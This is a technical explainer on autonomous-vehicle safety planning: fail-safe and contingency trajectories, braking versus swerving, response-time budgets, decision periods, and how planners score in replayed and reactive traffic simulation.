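Braking distance grows with the square of speed. A swerve into the next lane takes the same time at any speed (1.6 seconds in the earlier lane-change example), so its distance grows only in proportion to speed. At high speed, the ego vehicle can therefore wait longer before swerving than before braking.

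A moving vehicle ahead changes the comparison because it covers some distance while it brakes. The table gives the shortest gap from which each manoeuvre still works, assuming a response time of 0.3 seconds, braking of 8 m/s², sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² and lanes 3.5 metres wide.

| Situation | Braking | Swerving |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle, ego vehicle at 12.5 m/s | 13.5 m | 20.3 m |
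| Stationary obstacle, ego vehicle at 25 m/s | 46.6 m | 40.6 m |
| Both vehicles at 25 m/s, the one ahead brakes at 8 m/s² | 7.5 m | 10.5 m |
| The same, but the ego vehicle can brake at only 5 m/s² | 30.9 m | 10.5 m |

With these values, the planner can wait longer to swerve around a stationary obstacle than to brake for it at speeds above 21 m/s (76 km/h). If the vehicle ahead is moving and both vehicles can brake equally hard, the planner can wait longer to brake than to swerve, because the two braking distances cancel out and only the response time matters. Swerving has the advantage again if the vehicle ahead can brake much harder than the ego vehicle.

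In the cut-out example, a swerve with the same half-second delay would take 45.6 metres, so it could succeed where braking fails. But the car needs a free neighbouring lane to swerve into, and the lead vehicle has just moved into one.

Swerving also uses grip that the tyres need for braking. If they can provide 8 m/s² in total and the swerve takes 6.4 m/s², only √(8² − 6.4²) = 4.8 m/s² is left for braking. The distances in the table also leave out straightening up in the new lane. The program therefore plans the whole manoeuvre before accepting a swerve, and if it can't find one, the ego vehicle follows its previous fail-safe trajectory.

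### Tests in a BMW

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car avoided a collision in all of them. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) describes the conditions. The tests took place over two days on a fenced site near Maisach in Germany, at up to 15 m/s and in weather from heavy rain to sunshine. Foam dummies served as stationary cars and pedestrians. For safety, the researchers allowed no other traffic on the site, so every other moving car was simulated and added to the BMW's model of its surroundings.

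In one cut-in test, the BMW was travelling at 12.56 m/s. A simulated car about 45 metres away in the left lane, initially travelling at 13.89 m/s, cut in and then braked hard. The time-to-react was 3.25 seconds, after which the BMW swerved onto the shoulder with a sideways acceleration of up to 4.1 m/s². Swerving remained possible a quarter of a second longer than braking. The settings limited braking to 4 m/s² but allowed a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², which favoured swerving.

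In a second cut-in test, the researchers did not let the BMW use the shoulder. The BMW was travelling at 13.78 m/s with a gap of 54 metres, and the simulated car's occupancy set blocked the left lane. The BMW braked after a time-to-react of 2.75 seconds. It had less time than in the first test despite the longer gap, probably because it was going faster and could not use the shoulder.

The researchers also replaced the ordinary planner with one that chose random speeds, weaved from side to side and had no collision avoidance. In one run the BMW accelerated towards a foam car, reaching about 10 m/s. The fail-safe trajectory took over after 7 seconds and stopped the BMW directly in front of the foam car.

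These tests show that a real car can carry out the emergency manoeuvres, even near the limits of what passengers would tolerate. They don't show how soon the sensors would detect a real car changing lanes, or how other drivers would react to a sudden swerve.

A fallback can also abandon a lane change. Pek replayed a recording of dense traffic in Munich, in which the ego vehicle planned to merge ahead of a car approaching from behind. That car might have accelerated into the space, so the first fail-safe trajectory would have returned the ego vehicle to its old lane. After 0.6 seconds, new measurements showed there was enough room, and the ego vehicle completed the lane change without using a fallback.

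### Needless braking in a replayed drive

Pek and Althoff recorded a person driving a 17-kilometre route between Munich and Unterschleißheim four times to find out how often the method would interrupt normal driving. They ran the verification afterwards, using the driver's current steering and acceleration, held constant for six seconds, in place of an intended trajectory.

The researchers analysed the drive with the most interventions, which lasted 21 minutes. Of 6,157 verification attempts, 101 (1.6%) failed. They examined each failure and judged 47 justified and 54 needless.

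| Cause of the failed verification | Attempts | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Very uncertain sensor data | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Yes |
| Traffic model lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| Solver found no trajectory although one existed | 14 | No |
| Another vehicle left the mapped road | 7 | No |

At this checking rate, a 1.6% failure rate means almost five failures a minute. Several failures could come from the same situation, so there were fewer separate interventions. For example, all seven cases of a vehicle leaving the mapped road involved one car entering a parking area. That situation also led to the longest needless intervention, which would have slowed the ego vehicle from 13.6 to 8.9 m/s in 1.75 seconds. Pek and Althoff expect that passengers would not notice this immediately, which seems optimistic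 for braking that averages 2.7 m/s².

Most of the needless failures would disappear if the traffic model included right-of-way rules. An automated planner that kept its distance would also avoid many of the justified failures. But the other drivers in a recording can't respond to the ego vehicle's braking, so the replay leaves out any new conflicts that an intervention might cause.

The ordinary planner also affects how harsh the interventions are. Pek replayed a left turn with a planner that ignored all other traffic. The fail-safe trajectories still kept the ego vehicle safe, but it approached the junction too fast and had to brake at up to 6 m/s². With a good planner, the ego vehicle slows down before a fail-safe trajectory is needed.

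### One first action for two futures

In contingency planning, the planner computes two trajectories together, one for the likely future and one for a dangerous alternative, and requires both to begin with the same actions. This lets it postpone choosing between them until it has seen more of what the other driver is doing.

In the overtaking example, the ego vehicle could hold 25 m/s for 2.7 seconds before it had to brake. If it slows to 24 m/s at once, it needs a gap of only 23 metres and approaches the other car at 4 m/s, so it has a little over four seconds before it must brake. Slowing slightly helps if the other car pulls out and causes little delay if it doesn't. A fail-safe planner would not make this adjustment, because it attaches the fallback to an intended trajectory that has already been chosen elsewhere.

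Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, compute two four-second trajectories. The first assumes that other vehicles keep their current velocity. The second must avoid every position those vehicles could reach. The two trajectories must be the same for about the first 0.4 seconds.

Their program learns the size of these sets during the drive. It starts by assuming that a driver accelerates or brakes by no more than 0.2 m/s² and moves sideways by no more than 0.1 m/s². Whenever it observes a stronger movement, it widens the range to include that movement, so the set stays small for a steady driver and grows quickly for an erratic one.

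A barrier condition keeps the second trajectory out of the sets. Let *d*<sub>*k*</sub> be the ego vehicle's distance from the centre of a set at step *k*, scaled so that *d* = 1 at the edge. The trajectory must satisfy

*d*<sub>*k*+1</sub> − 1 ≥ (1 − *α*)(*d*<sub>*k*</sub> − 1).

With *α* = 0.8, the value in the simulations, the ego vehicle can use up at most 80% of its remaining margin in one step, so it can approach the edge of the set but never cross it.

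Yang and colleagues tested the planner on a cut-in from recorded American motorway traffic. A car begins to change lanes, pauses, and then continues abruptly just as the ego vehicle arrives. They ran each planner three times from each of eleven starting distances, for 33 runs each. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is a measure of discomfort.

| Planner | Runs with a collision | Mean speed | Peak sideways jerk |
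|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-velocity forecast only | 27% | 19.9 m/s | 3.2 m/s³ |
| Two trajectories, learned range | 0% | 19.3 m/s | 3.1 m/s³ |
| Two trajectories, fixed range of ±3 m/s² | 0% | 15.8 m/s | 7.1 m/s³ |
| One trajectory, learned range | 0% | 14.3 m/s | 10.2 m/s³ |

The contingency planner with learned ranges avoided every collision and was only 3% slower than the planner that relied on its forecast. Planning for a fixed range of ±3 m/s² reduced speed by a further 18%. The slowest planner also used learned ranges, but its single trajectory had to be safe for every possibility within them. This suggests the contingency planner's second trajectory accounts for much of the benefit, although the slowest planner also used a different optimisation method.

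All the runs are variations on one cut-in. Even if they were independent samples, 33 runs without a collision would only rule out a collision rate above about 9%, at 95% confidence.

The guarantee can also fail when another vehicle cuts in. It holds only while the other driver's movements stay within the learned range, and in normal driving the proof requires that range to stay unchanged for longer than the planning horizon. A driver who swerves sharply after holding a steady course breaks this condition just when the ego vehicle needs the protection. The program widens the range at the next step, but by then a safe trajectory may no longer exist. Starting with the widest physically possible range would prevent this failure, but the ego vehicle would drive more slowly. Even the fixed range in the table is far narrower than the 8 m/s² in SPOT's examples.

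The length of the shared beginning also affects how cautiously the vehicle drives. In a simulated junction, when the two trajectories had to match for at least 1.6 seconds, the ego vehicle slowed down until the other driver's intention was clear. When they had to match for 0.8 seconds or less, it committed earlier and left smaller margins.

Yang and colleagues also tried the planner on two one-tenth-scale model cars. The ego vehicle overtook both a steady car and one that swerved erratically, and left more room for the second. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, so the experiment did not test the planner with a car's own sensors.

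### Recognising a lane change early

A planner can also slow down at the first sign that another vehicle is moving over. The program in *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Talluri, Madsen and Weidl, 2025) estimates the probability of a cut-in ten times a second from the other vehicle's sideways speed and its sideways distance from the ego vehicle. It uses a Bayesian network, a model that combines uncertain evidence into probabilities. The program also checks the sideways clearance and the time to collision before braking.

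In simulation, the network recognised cut-ins at least 1.5 seconds earlier than a careful-driver model associated with UN Regulation No. 157. In the overtaking example, braking gently at 2 m/s² for those 1.5 seconds would slow the ego vehicle from 25 to 22 m/s and reduce the gap it needs from 26.6 to 16.3 metres.

In simulated cut-ins at 70 to 130 km/h, the ego vehicle crashed in 9.2% of runs with the network, 10.6% with RSS and 25.3% with the careful-driver model. At 10 to 60 km/h, it crashed slightly less often with RSS (5.5%) than with the network (6.8%). Early recognition therefore adds little to a rule that already requires long gaps. These crash rates are high because the simulations include extreme cases, such as a car entering at 10 km/h in front of an ego vehicle travelling at 110 km/h.

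Talluri and colleagues simulated only cut-ins, so their results do not show how often the ego vehicle would brake for a car that drifts towards the lane marking and then straightens up. A more sensitive detector gives earlier warnings but also more false ones, and how much a false warning matters depends on how hard the ego vehicle brakes in response. Slowing slightly is a better response to a doubtful warning than making an emergency stop.

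In Pek's driving-simulator study, 31 participants drove through five motorway scenes with traffic jams or cut-ins, using adaptive cruise control with and without fail-safe planning. They felt significantly safer with fail-safe planning in four scenes and significantly more comfortable in three. Early warning may also explain part of this result, because only the version with fail-safe planning received information about vehicles that were cutting in.

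### Filtering a learned planner

A fail-safe trajectory can protect any intended trajectory, including one from a machine-learned planner that engineers cannot verify directly. A filter can reduce emergency manoeuvres by taking several proposals from such a planner and using the first safe one.

In SanDRA, a system from Lin and colleagues, a language model ranks three proposals, each combining an action along the road with a choice of lane. The program translates each proposal into a logical formula. "Accelerate" requires the acceleration to stay above 0.2 m/s² throughout, and "left lane" requires the ego vehicle to eventually reach the left lane and remain there.

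For each formula, the program computes the states that the ego vehicle could reach while satisfying the formula and avoiding other traffic. If no such states remain before the end of the horizon, the program rejects the formula and tries the next one. If all three formulas fail, the ego vehicle executes a fail-safe trajectory.

In one example, the ego vehicle was approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s and the user had asked it to drive faster. The language model's first choice was to accelerate and move to the right lane. The program rejected this plan because the set of safe states became empty after 2.4 seconds. Moving right at the same speed failed too, but slowing down in the current lane passed. When the researchers added German traffic rules, slowing down also failed, because the ego vehicle could not keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. It had to use the fail-safe trajectory and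 stop.

An empty reachable set proves that an action is unsafe, but a non-empty one does not guarantee a safe path, because the program's slightly enlarged set may include states that the ego vehicle cannot reach. A trajectory planner still has to find a drivable path inside the set, and the ego vehicle needs the fail-safe trajectory in case there is none.

Lin and colleagues also tested the filter on 800 recorded urban scenes, and at least one of the three proposals passed in 99.8% of them. However, the test compared the proposals with what the other drivers actually did, not with everything they might have done. It also provides little evidence about lane changes, which made up less than 2% of the recorded actions. When the human driver did change lanes, the language model's first proposal matched that choice in fewer than 2% of cases.

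### The risk from behind

Every late fallback relies on the driver behind to react in time. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s and another car is following 20 metres behind at the same speed. The ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² because a car ahead might cut in. If the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard, the two collide after three seconds with a speed difference of 8 m/s (29 km/h). Under the rules in the traffic model, the driver behind is at fault for following too closely. But if the car ahead never cuts in, the ego vehicle's emergency braking has caused an unnecessary crash.

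Earlier and gentler braking reduces this risk. If the ego vehicle slows by only 3 m/s and the driver behind does the same a second later, the gap between them shrinks by 3 metres. But braking early also means slowing down for many lane changes that never happen, which delays the ego vehicle's passengers and the traffic behind. The longer gap in front also gives other drivers more room to cut in.

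## Does deciding more often make a plan safer?

A planner that decides more often can respond sooner when another vehicle changes lanes, so it has less need to brake in advance for lane changes that may never happen. Gu therefore recommends a shorter decision period when the search for a safe strategy fails. In a model that ignores computing time, halving the period can't make the ego vehicle less safe, because the planner could make each of its old choices twice in a row and drive as before. On the road, computing takes time, and the decision period is only one of several delays.

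### What makes up the response time

Suppose another vehicle starts to move over just after the ego vehicle's sensors have taken a reading. The movement first shows up in the next reading, up to one sensing period later. The computer then needs time to turn that reading into positions and speeds. If it finishes just after the planner has made a decision, the new information waits up to one decision period. The planner still has to compute and check a new plan, and the brakes take time to act. The worst-case response time is therefore

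*ρ* = *T*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>s</sub> + *T*<sub>d</sub> + *c*<sub>d</sub> + *δ*,

where *T*<sub>s</sub> is the sensing period, *c*<sub>s</sub> the time to process a reading, *T*<sub>d</sub> the decision period, *c*<sub>d</sub> the time to compute and check a plan, and *δ* the delay in the brakes or steering. The table adds up an example.

| Part of the response time | Longest delay | Distance at 25 m/s |
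|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next reading | 0.10 s | 2.5 m |
| Processing the reading | 0.10 s | 2.5 m |
| Wait for the next decision | 0.20 s | 5.0 m |
| Computing and checking the plan | 0.05 s | 1.25 m |
| Brakes | 0.37 s | 9.25 m |
| **Total** | **0.82 s** | **20.5 m** |

The brake delay comes from a simulation of adaptive cruise control in *Why Anticipatory Sensing Matters in Commercial ACC Systems under Cut-In Scenarios* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). The deceleration builds up gradually and reaches 63% of its final value after 0.37 seconds. Over a full stop, this gradual build-up adds about as much distance as a pure delay of 0.37 seconds.

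The two waits can overlap. In Gu's model, the planner always decides immediately after a reading, so if the decision period is a multiple of the sensing period, the longest total wait is one decision period.

### Where the benefit levels off

Only the decision period varies in the next table. The other delays stay at 0.62 seconds, and the ego vehicle brakes from 25 m/s at 6 m/s².

| Decision period | Longest wait, as distance | Total stopping distance |
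|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 25 m | 92.6 m |
| 0.5 s | 12.5 m | 80.1 m |
| 0.2 s | 5 m | 72.6 m |
| 0.1 s | 2.5 m | 70.1 m |
| 0.05 s | 1.25 m | 68.8 m |

Cutting the planning period from 1 second to 0.1 seconds shortens the stopping distance by up to 22.5 metres. Halving it to 0.05 seconds saves only another 1.25 metres. Braking takes 52 metres and the other delays add 15.5, and a shorter period reduces neither. Once the period is down to about 0.1 seconds, other changes help more. Driving 1 m/s slower shortens the stopping distance by 4.8 metres, while a planner that decided continuously would shorten it by only 2.5.

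Responding slightly sooner can still prevent a crash. In the earlier cut-out example with a 25-metre gap, the ego vehicle responded after 0.5 seconds and hit the stopped car at 5 m/s. With a response time of 0.4 seconds, it would have stopped 0.4 metres short. But when the lead vehicle swerved only 20 metres before the stopped car, the ego vehicle would have hit the car at 9 m/s even if it had started braking instantly.

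In the cut-in example where the other car braked fully, an ego vehicle that can brake at 8 m/s² would have had to respond within 0.24 seconds. The brake delay in the first table is already longer than that.

Measurements also show that the response time can be much longer than the decision period. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, tested driving software that runs about ten times a second. They made an object appear in front of a simulated car 500 times and timed the reaction. In 99% of the runs, the software reacted within 0.319 seconds, about three times the decision period. The simulator supplied the positions of other vehicles directly, so this figure leaves out the time that real sensors and object detection need.

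### How many readings a second are enough?

Perception software often waits for several readings before it accepts that a new object is real, so the delay before it responds can span several sensing periods. In *Zhuyi*, Hsiao, Hari and colleagues (2022) calculate how slowly each camera can run without causing a collision. For every nearby vehicle, they find the longest processing time per image that still lets the ego vehicle brake in time. Each camera's minimum rate is one divided by the shortest of these times among the vehicles in its view.

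In their calculation, the software needs five images to confirm an object. In a simplified version for the cut-out example, the ego vehicle travels at 25 m/s, brakes at 6 m/s² and needs six readings, one to detect the stopped car and five to confirm it. The other delays are zero.

| Distance at which the stopped car comes into view | Time left before braking must start | Readings needed per second |
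|---|---|---|
| 87.5 m | 1.42 s | 4.2 |
| 62.5 m | 0.42 s | 14.4 |
| 57 m | 0.20 s | 30.5 |
| 52 m | None | No rate is enough |

Hsiao and colleagues applied their method to driving software from the chipmaker NVIDIA in nine simulated scenes, including several cut-ins and cut-outs. In the cut-outs, cars on both sides meant the software could avoid a collision only by braking. The cameras took 30 images a second, and the software could avoid collisions while processing at most 36% of them, or about 11 a second. The researchers also ran the software at fixed rates between 1 and 30 images a second to find the rates at which collisions began, and their estimates proved conservative.

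When Hsiao and colleagues analysed a finished test, their program had data on what the other vehicles did next. On the road, it would have to use forecasts. They suggest considering several possible trajectories for each vehicle, but if none includes a cut-in, the relevant camera may be running slowly when one begins.

### Collisions between two readings

A long sensing period can also make a verification result wrong, because a program that checks for collisions only at the readings can miss one that happens between them. Suppose two cars, each 4.5 metres long, are in the same lane and one approaches the other at a relative speed of 20 m/s. In a simple model that lets them pass through each other, they overlap for (4.5 + 4.5) / 20 = 0.45 seconds. With a sensing period of 0.5 seconds, one reading can come just before the overlap and the next just after it, so the program records no collision.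 For oncoming cars with a relative speed of 50 m/s, the overlap lasts only 0.18 seconds.

SPOT avoids this problem by testing all the space a vehicle could occupy during each interval. Gu's model uses separate readings, so the sensing period has to be short enough for the scene.

Gu tested this on the left turn at a junction. Gu first used Uppaal to produce a safety shield, a strategy that permits only actions found to be safe, then simulated the shielded vehicle 100 times in each of three settings and recorded its distance from another vehicle.

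| Decimal places in the software's values | Sensing period | Did any run come closer than the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 time unit | Yes |
| 4 | 2 time units | Yes |
| 4 | 1 time unit | No |

Either coarse numbers or slow readings were enough to reduce the margin, even though the vehicle took only actions that the shield allowed. The threshold was three times the distance that counted as a collision, so a run below it was not necessarily a crash. The shield may have permitted some of these close approaches, because its query ruled out only collisions and leaving the road. A hundred runs without a breach can't exclude a breach rate of up to about 3%. Gu varied the sensing period here, so the experiment doesn't show what a shorter decision period would have achieved.

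### Larger searches and less time for each

Every additional decision multiplies the possibilities a search has to cover. If the ego vehicle can choose among three actions, a four-second plan has 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 possible sequences at one decision a second, 6,561 at two, and about 3.5 billion at five. A model checker's work still grows quickly, even though it doesn't list every sequence.

The exponential growth that Gu and colleagues measured in CommonUppRoad came from the search for a safe strategy. The time to learn an efficient way of driving within that strategy rose only linearly. Learning without a safe strategy took less time per round, but it could take longer in total than the exhaustive search, counting the rounds that failed verification. The researchers lengthened the drive instead of shortening the decision period, but both changes add decisions to the search.

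A shorter period also leaves less time to finish each check. In the ten short scenes described earlier, the search for a safe strategy took between 0.05 and 29 seconds, and only two searches finished within 0.1 seconds. In Pek and Althoff's scheme, the ego vehicle keeps to its last verified plan until a new one passes. If the period is too short for the check, the vehicle can therefore start an emergency manoeuvre that it would have avoided with a longer period.

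Model checking can be fast if the model is small. Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, built a model checker into the software of a small robot. When the robot's laser scanner detects an obstacle, the program builds a model of about 15 states from the latest scan. It then tests the statement that no safe sequence of moves leads past the obstacle. If the statement is false, the counterexample is a safe sequence, which the robot uses as its plan.

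Each plan took less than 22 milliseconds, within the researchers' 100-millisecond deadline. In 45 runs to escape a cul-de-sac, the robot hit nothing, while a version that reacted one step at a time collided three times. But the method assumes that everything around the robot stands still, and it searches only for a safe path, not a safe strategy.

Chandler and colleagues also describe an earlier system that planned overtaking in a driving simulation. Its search took about 20 milliseconds, but preparing the model and exchanging data with the simulator took about 3 seconds, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 75 metres. Another system used Uppaal to steer flexible needles and took between 0.04 and 7 seconds per plan.

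### Noisy readings

Deciding more often also gives the planner more opportunities to act on a mistake. Suppose each reading has a 1% chance of wrongly showing that a neighbouring car is cutting in. A planner that acts on one reading a second will respond to an average of 36 false cut-ins an hour, and one that acts on ten a second will respond to 360. It may brake, see that the car is staying in its lane, speed up again and then brake for the next false reading.

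If the faster planner waits for two such readings in a row, the number falls to about 3.6 an hour, and the wait adds only 0.1 seconds. This assumes the errors are independent. But glare or a poorly visible lane marking can spoil many consecutive readings, so the improvement will usually be smaller.

One reason to separate the decision period from the sensing period is that frequent readings let the ego vehicle detect a change early and confirm it, even if the planner makes fewer decisions. Some drives need a decision at only a few critical moments. Gu warns that with very short decision periods, a learning program may spend its time on trivial behaviour. The paper suggests starting with a long decision period and an ordinary sensing period, then checking whether a safe strategy exists. If one does, engineers can divide the drive at the decision points and refine each part separately.

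### Replanning when something changes

A planner can also wait for an event instead of deciding at fixed intervals. Wang, Typaldos and colleagues (2025), in *VisioPath*, compute a new plan when any of these things happens:

- The current plan reaches the end of its horizon.
- A new vehicle appears.
- A vehicle is more than 2 metres from its forecast position.
- A neighbouring vehicle changes lanes.

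To prevent noisy readings from causing constant replanning, they require at least one second between plans.

These rules save computing time, but they can delay a response to a lane change. Suppose a neighbouring car moves sideways at 1 m/s from the middle of a 3.5-metre lane. If the program assigns the car to a lane by its centre, it registers the lane change after 1.75 seconds, although the side of a 2-metre-wide car crosses the marking after 0.75 seconds. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² is 2 metres behind a constant-speed forecast after 0.7 seconds. If the planner has just produced a plan, the minimum interval can delay the next one by up to a second, as long as the worst-case wait with a fixed one-second decision period. A car travelling at 25 m/s covers 25 metres in that time.

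Wang and colleagues add a check that looks three seconds ahead and requests a new plan if the current one leaves too little room. In simulated motorway traffic, the collision rate fell from 29% to zero when they added it. However, they counted a collision whenever the check found an overlap or too small a margin, so the result mainly shows that the final plans passed the check. Their comparisons varied how the planner obtained its first rough trajectory, so they don't show how much the event rules contributed.

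In *Event-Adaptive Motion Planning with Distilled Vision-Language Model in Safety-Critical Situations*, Huang, You and colleagues (2026) use events to decide when a robot needs slower, more thorough reasoning. A fast controller steers the robot continuously. Up to three times a second, a small vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, checks the last three images for unusual behaviour. If it finds any, a second model chooses a response, such as yielding or following cautiously, and the program adjusts the controller's priorities and minimum distance to match. The controller keeps its old settings until the second model has finished.

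An earlier system used its larger model only when it detected an unfamiliar object. That rule would miss an ordinary car that suddenly cuts in, so Huang and colleagues look for unusual behaviour instead. They also require several positive checks within a short period before the program reacts, and they keep each new setting for a minimum time so the robot doesn't switch back and forth. If the program needs two positive checks at three a second, it can take up to 0.67 seconds to react, plus the models' computing time. The fast controller therefore still has to handle a very close cut-in by itself.

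### Sensing delay and anticipation

Faster sensing and decisions can at best reduce the response time to zero. If the ego vehicle anticipates a cut-in, it can start slowing before the other car enters its lane. Zhang and colleagues compared the effects of delay and anticipation in adaptive cruise control, using settings fitted to data from commercial systems.

They assumed a sensing delay of up to 0.3 seconds. During the delay, the system keeps following the original lead vehicle. If that vehicle is pulling away, the ego vehicle may accelerate towards the car that has just cut in.

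In one simulation, a car cut in and briefly slowed down. The smallest gap was 3.4 metres without a delay and 0.8 metres with a delay of 0.3 seconds. When the system had the same delay but anticipated the cut-in by one second, the smallest gap was 7.1 metres.

Zhang and colleagues then simulated a range of cut-ins with fifty different settings of the system. The other car entered up to 5 metres closer than the system's target distance and up to 5 m/s slower than the ego vehicle. Without a delay, there were no collisions. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the average collision probability was 10%, and 0.6 seconds of anticipation reduced it to 1%. The probability varied widely between cut-ins. With the delay and no anticipation, it was 80% for a car that entered 5 metres too close and 5 m/s slower, but only 2% for one that entered 3 metres too close and 3 m/s slower.

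The delay also made ordinary following less stable. All 334 settings in the data were stable without a delay, but only 208 remained stable with a delay of 0.3 seconds. With the other 126, a small disturbance led to ever larger swings in the gap.

A system with a shorter delay doesn't need to anticipate a cut-in as early, so it can wait longer for evidence that the other car is changing lanes. In one group of cut-ins, the system needed 0.6 seconds of anticipation to prevent every collision when its delay was 0.2 seconds, but only 0.4 seconds when its delay was 0.1 seconds.

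Anticipation would probably work less well in traffic than these results suggest. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the system recognises 99.7% of cut-ins, a figure from another study. They left out false alarms because these do not increase the risk of hitting the car ahead, but braking for a cut-in that never happens can still cause a collision with the car behind.

### Planning on a remote computer

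Some developers want to move part of the computing to a server outside the vehicle, which reduces the load on the vehicle's computer but adds radio transmission time. When Dehler and colleagues moved trajectory planning to a simulated roadside server, the response time that covered 99% of runs rose from 0.319 to 0.450 seconds. With the braking values used earlier in the RSS example, this extra delay increases the safe distance between two cars at 25 m/s from 34.7 to 39.5 metres.

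The program therefore uses the remote planner only while the gap is large enough. If the gap becomes too short for remote planning, the program prepares to switch by starting the vehicle's own planner at a reduced rate, which cuts the switching time from 0.096 to 0.054 seconds. In the example, the program would prepare to switch when the gap fell below 39.5 metres and switch at 36.7 metres.

Dehler and colleagues tried this in eight drives in the German city of Ulm, using a second car to create dangerous situations. They added 0.3 seconds to the assumed response times for these drives to make such situations easier to produce. Seven times, the program began to prepare but the gap recovered, so no switch was necessary. Six times, the program prepared and then switched. Four times, the situation became dangerous too suddenly for the program to prepare. A close cut-in can cause this by shortening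 the gap by far more than the 2.8 metres between the two limits in the example.

Delays also matter when an automated vehicle asks a person to help it make decisions, and *LAVQA* (2025) examines such a system. In a simulated merge, the real risk of collision peaked about 0.3 seconds after it first rose sharply. The system detected the increase 0.12 seconds late with a delay of 0.1 seconds, and 0.48 seconds late with a delay of 0.4 seconds. In another scene, with delays of 0.3 seconds or more, the system had not yet registered a high risk when the collision happened.

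An average or typical delay is therefore a poor basis for a safe distance. Dehler and colleagues use the delay that 99% of cycles stay within, which their software would exceed about once every ten seconds. They consider this acceptable because the next cycle starts 0.1 seconds later and will probably be fast enough. But they note that dense traffic increases computing time, so several slow cycles may occur in a row when the ego vehicle has the least room.

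## How do planners that pass set scenarios fare in simulated and test-track traffic?

Simulation lets researchers put a planner among drivers who cut in, brake late or run a red light, without endangering anyone. The studies below measure how well planners that succeed in chosen scenarios perform in traffic, and the results depend heavily on how the simulator moves the other vehicles. Most of these planners had not been formally verified, so the results can't show how often a proof fails.

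### Replayed and reactive traffic

The simplest method is to replay a recording of real traffic. The ego vehicle takes the place of the car that made the recording, and every other vehicle moves exactly as it did in the recording. The movements are real, but the other vehicles can't respond to the ego vehicle. Suppose the recorded car and the one behind it were travelling at 25 m/s, 20 metres apart. If the planner drives at 20 m/s instead, the replayed follower runs into the ego vehicle four seconds later, although a real driver would have slowed down.

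In reactive simulation, a program controls the other vehicles and takes account of what the ego vehicle does. The usual choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a vehicle's acceleration to

*a*[1 − (*v* / *v*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*δ*</sup> − (*s*\* / *s*)²].

Here *a* is the greatest acceleration, *v* the vehicle's speed, *v*<sub>0</sub> the speed its driver wants, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *s*\* the gap the driver wants. The exponent *δ* controls how gradually the vehicle approaches *v*<sub>0</sub>.

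The formula includes only the vehicle ahead in the same lane, so an IDM driver doesn't respond to a car that is about to merge. Once the simulator counts that car as in the lane, the gap *s* drops suddenly. If *s* falls to half the desired gap while the driver is at the desired speed, the acceleration is *a*(1 − 1 − 4) = −4*a*. With *a* = 1.5 m/s², the IDM driver brakes at 6 m/s² for a merge that a human driver would probably have anticipated.

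Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, ran the same four planners in replayed and reactive traffic, in 656 matched pairs of drives. They counted a collision as the ego vehicle's fault unless that vehicle was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. Collisions that were not its fault fell from 195 in replayed traffic to 9 in reactive traffic. Almost all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the ego vehicle. Most happened because the replayed vehicles could not slow down.

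The ego vehicle was at fault in 113 collisions in replayed traffic and 139 in reactive traffic, but this difference could be due to chance, so the researchers' conclusion that replay undercounts such collisions is uncertain. About a third of the 139 collisions happened when the ego vehicle had strayed too far from the recorded drive for the simulated camera images to be reliable.

Results also depend on the kind of reactive traffic. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced their traffic with a few IDM vehicles, about half of the drives switched between collision and no collision, compared with 5% to 6% when they repeated drives unchanged. The replacement also made the traffic sparser, so the driver model can't account for all the difference.

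In *Dash2Sim*, a 2026 study that built simulations of roadworks from dashcam videos, the results in reactive and replayed traffic were very similar. One rule-based planner left the drivable area in 27.3% of scenes and had collisions in only 2.2%, so most of its failures came from the road layout, which is the same in both kinds of traffic.

### The same planners in different traffic

*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) compared planners on nuPlan, a collection of about 1,300 hours of recorded driving with its own simulator. A drive scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision or leaves the road. Otherwise it scores up to 100 for progress, safe margins and comfort. The researchers tested the planners in replayed traffic, IDM traffic and traffic generated by SMART, a learned model that predicts how every vehicle will move over the next half second.

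| Planner | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitates human drivers) | 90 | 83 | 78 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 94 | 93 | 90 |
| Recorded human path | 94 | 80 | 76 |

The last row shows the weakness of repeating a fixed path. The human drove well among the original vehicles, but the ego vehicle follows the same path even when the simulated vehicles do something else. Planners that learn by imitating recordings have a similar weakness. *CaRL* (2025), which introduced the planner of that name, attributes the imitation planners' lower scores in IDM traffic to their training in traffic that did not react.

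Hagedorn and colleagues also tested lane changes in light, medium and dense traffic. In dense traffic, CaRL's score fell from 66 among IDM vehicles to 29 among SMART vehicles. CaRL had trained with IDM vehicles, which don't contest gaps the way human drivers do. In one drive, it caused a collision by changing lanes suddenly inside a junction. PDM-Closed's score fell less, from 62 to 46, but it can't change lanes, which was the difficult part of the test. Each density had only ten scenes, so a single drive could shift an average by up to ten points.

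A different learned traffic model can reverse the effect. In *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025), Diffusion Planner's score rose from 83 to 88 when learned traffic replaced IDM traffic, whereas it fell from 83 to 78 in the study by Hagedorn and colleagues. The two studies used different selections of scenes. In *nuPlan-R*, only the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle could react, and the rest replayed their recorded motion. The recorded human path scored 94 in this traffic, which suggests the other vehicles stayed close to the recording. That would favour a planner trained to imitate recorded drivers.

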